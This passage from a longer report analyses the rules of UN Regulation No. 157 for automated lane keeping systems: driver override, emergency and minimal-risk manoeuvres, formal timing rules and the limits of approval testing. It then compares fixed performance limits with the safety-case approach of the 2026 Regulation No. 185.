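The system may activate only if the driver deliberately switches it on. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available, and the road and weather must be suitable. The system must have passed its self-check and have no relevant failure, and its data recorder must be working. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally issue a transition demand at once.

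The driver can switch the system off with a dedicated control or take over with the steering wheel and pedals. An *override* takes priority over the system's command but does not necessarily switch the system off.

| Driver's action | Effect on the system's command | Does it switch the system off? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers firmly enough | Overrides the steering | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel |
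| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides the speed control | Only if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Accelerates | May override the speed control | Only if the driver is holding the wheel |

A driver who brakes without touching the wheel controls the speed while the system still steers. The system must then issue a transition demand. Any rule that only one party may be in control must therefore apply to each actuator separately, as in Autoware's interface.

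According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules allow exceptions. Manufacturers may design the system to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and to delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger.

An *emergency manoeuvre* is hard braking or swerving to avoid a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. It may end only when the danger has disappeared or the driver has switched the system off. The system then continues to operate, and the car may drive off again by itself even after coming to a standstill. The rule for ending the manoeuvre sets a condition but no minimum time, the reverse of the sign-reading car's R9.

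UN Regulation No. 157 has much stricter rules than Autoware for leaving a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Autoware can abandon a stop once the fault clears, but the regulation requires the manoeuvre to continue until the car has stopped or the driver switches the system off. The system must then switch off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after a new "engine start/run cycle".

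If an obstacle appears during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the regulation requires the car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre as well. The emergency rule then requires full braking if necessary, while the minimal-risk rule limits deceleration to 4 m/s² except for very short periods or in a severe failure. Full braking is clearly the sensible choice, but the regulation does not specify which rule takes priority.

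### Two mode rules in formal notation

The rules for starting and ending an emergency manoeuvre fit into one formula in UPPAAL's notation:

```
A[] (active && risk) imply emergency
```

Whenever the system is active and a collision is imminent, an emergency manoeuvre must be under way. Taken literally, the manoeuvre has to begin at the same instant as the risk, which no real car can achieve. A usable version needs a stopwatch `r` that restarts when the risk arises, and a limit `L`:

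```
A[] (active && risk && r > L) imply emergency
```

The regulation gives no value for `L`, so it leaves open whether a one-second wait like Uber's would comply.

The meaning of `risk` is also open. The legal definition describes a situation that leads to a collision, which suggests a fact about the road, but software can act only on its estimate of that fact. If it loses track of a pedestrian, as Cruise's did in San Francisco, its estimate of the risk may fall to zero while the danger remains. Ending the manoeuvre at that point violates the rule if `risk` means the actual danger, but not if it means the software's estimate. A check that uses only the software's logs cannot show whether the danger had actually passed. If the estimate flickers from frame to frame, `r` also restarts each time, so the car could keep postponing the manoeuvre without violating the formula.

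The rule on reactivation looks simpler:

```
A[] (active && mrmEnded) imply restarted
```

The variable `mrmEnded` becomes true when the first minimal-risk manoeuvre ends. `restarted` becomes true at the next engine start/run cycle and false again when each later minimal-risk manoeuvre ends.

To set `restarted`, a programmer has to know what counts as a cycle. Many cars switch the engine off at a standstill and start it again automatically. The regulation exempts these automatic restarts from the rule that the system is off after each engine start, but the reactivation rule has no such exemption. An automatic restart might therefore meet the condition for reactivation. In 2024 the United Kingdom proposed clarifying the system's status after an engine start, and the supplement of June 2025 revised the terminology.

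It is also unclear whether the rule should apply to a driver who takes control one second into the manoeuvre. Read literally, the rule does apply, because switching the system off ends the manoeuvre. That driver would have to stop and restart the car before using the system again, even if the system had no fault.

### What approval tests can show about rare delays

The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance through track tests, a test on public roads and an audit of its safety documents. The audit matters most for conditions that the tests do not cover. The manufacturer must also have a process for keeping the system safe and compliant throughout its life. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party supported a proposal to align the rules for this process with those in a newer regulation on driver assistance.

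Track tests suit the cut-in rule well because engineers can set both speeds and the gap, but they are poor at finding rare delays. Suppose the software runs ten times a second and is dangerously late once in a million runs. If about ten runs matter in each cut-in, 100 tests cover 1,000 critical runs and have a 0.1% chance of including a late one. An hour on public roads covers 36,000 runs and has a 3.5% chance, but testers would probably not notice the delay unless the car needed to brake at that moment. In 100,000 cars that each use the system for an hour a day, the same fault would occur about 3,600 times a day.

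Evidence about such faults therefore has to come mainly from the audit, for example from worst-case timing analyses or long measurements under heavy load. The regulation helps a little by stating that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event and requiring the manufacturer to demonstrate how the design ensures this. A technical service could also cause the fault deliberately by delaying camera images just as a vehicle cuts in. This would show whether the car handles the delay, but not how often delays occur.

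The data recorder is of limited use for checking timing. It logs transition demands, emergency manoeuvres, minimal-risk manoeuvres and severe failures, but the regulation does not require it to log late software runs. Its time stamps have a resolution of one second and may be off by a second either way. If the errors in two time stamps are independent, a recorded gap of 10 s between a demand and a manoeuvre could be anything from 8 to 12 s. The time stamps are therefore too coarse to check the 0.35 s in the cut-in rule.

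### The 2026 regulation relies on a safety case

The new UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems in general, including those without a driver. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

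The forum adopted a companion text at the same time, a Global Technical Regulation for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained at the forum's March session that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

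The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the global draft. The draft requires, for example, that the system's driving not cause a collision, and that the system aim to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber's decision not to brake hard in Tempe would have conflicted with the second requirement. The annexes contain a few numbers, such as a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² that appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, but nothing comparable to the cut-in rule has been found in the published summaries.

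The manufacturer therefore has to choose its own time limits and justify them. The general standard is to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", which manufacturers may interpret differently. In the cut-in at a speed difference of 10 m/s, one manufacturer might assume a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s and so avoids a collision if the gap is above 11.8 m. Another might assume a delay of 0.75 s, which raises that gap to 15.8 m. The first manufacturer would then count a cut-in at 14 m as avoidable, while the second would not. The United Kingdom proposed guidance that would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard but would still allow different approaches (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

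Reporting after approval also has gaps. Manufacturers must report when a system needs to reach a safe stopped state but fails to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a comment by the engineering organisation SAE that manufacturers need not report when a system stops in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way there.

### Fixed numbers or a duty to justify them

The main advantage of a fixed number is that an outsider can check it. A test can show whether the car avoids the vehicle at 12 m, and the limit is the same for every manufacturer. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports safety cases but considers the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective criteria. It also wants someone independent to assess the manufacturer's claims, since a safety case could otherwise become a "documentation exercise".

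Carmakers partly agree. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, objects that the human-driver standard has no objective measure and that the global draft does not define how much validation is enough. It also says an absolute ban on causing collisions is unachievable, partly because of stopping distances and reaction times. But it wants regulators to set safety goals and let manufacturers decide how to meet them, and it complains that the rules on simulation even cover staff qualifications.

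The argument against fixed numbers is that they cover only the situations the rules describe. The cut-in rule does not apply if the other vehicle brakes after it enters the lane, and the regulation can use so few numbers partly because motorways exclude pedestrians and crossing traffic. City driving involves far too many situations to write a formula for each. Numbers can also become outdated, and changing them takes time. A safety case can be tailored to the vehicle and its surroundings, and can cover questions that an external test barely addresses, such as the longest software delay or what happens when two computers report different driving modes.

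The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it. A hazard the company has overlooked will probably be missing from the case too, and whether anyone notices depends on the reviewer. Type approval requires an authority to review the safety case before the car goes on sale, but there may be no such review where manufacturers certify their own cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess self-driving systems in complex traffic, which is a reason not to rely on a reviewer's judgement alone.

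Fixed limits and safety cases can be used together, and for timing that seems the better choice. A fixed limit can set the minimum in situations simple enough for a formula, while the safety case covers the remaining situations and the software's internal delays. Regulation No. 157 already does some of this, using a formula for cut-ins and a human-driver standard for other conditions. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles also combine performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation. China has told the UN working party that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

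The new regulation could weaken the existing minimum. A proposed supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation No. 157 if it already has approval under the new regulation. The ten-second wait and the cut-in formula would then no longer apply to that system, although an approval authority could still ask the manufacturer to justify a car that reacts more slowly than Regulation No. 157 allows.
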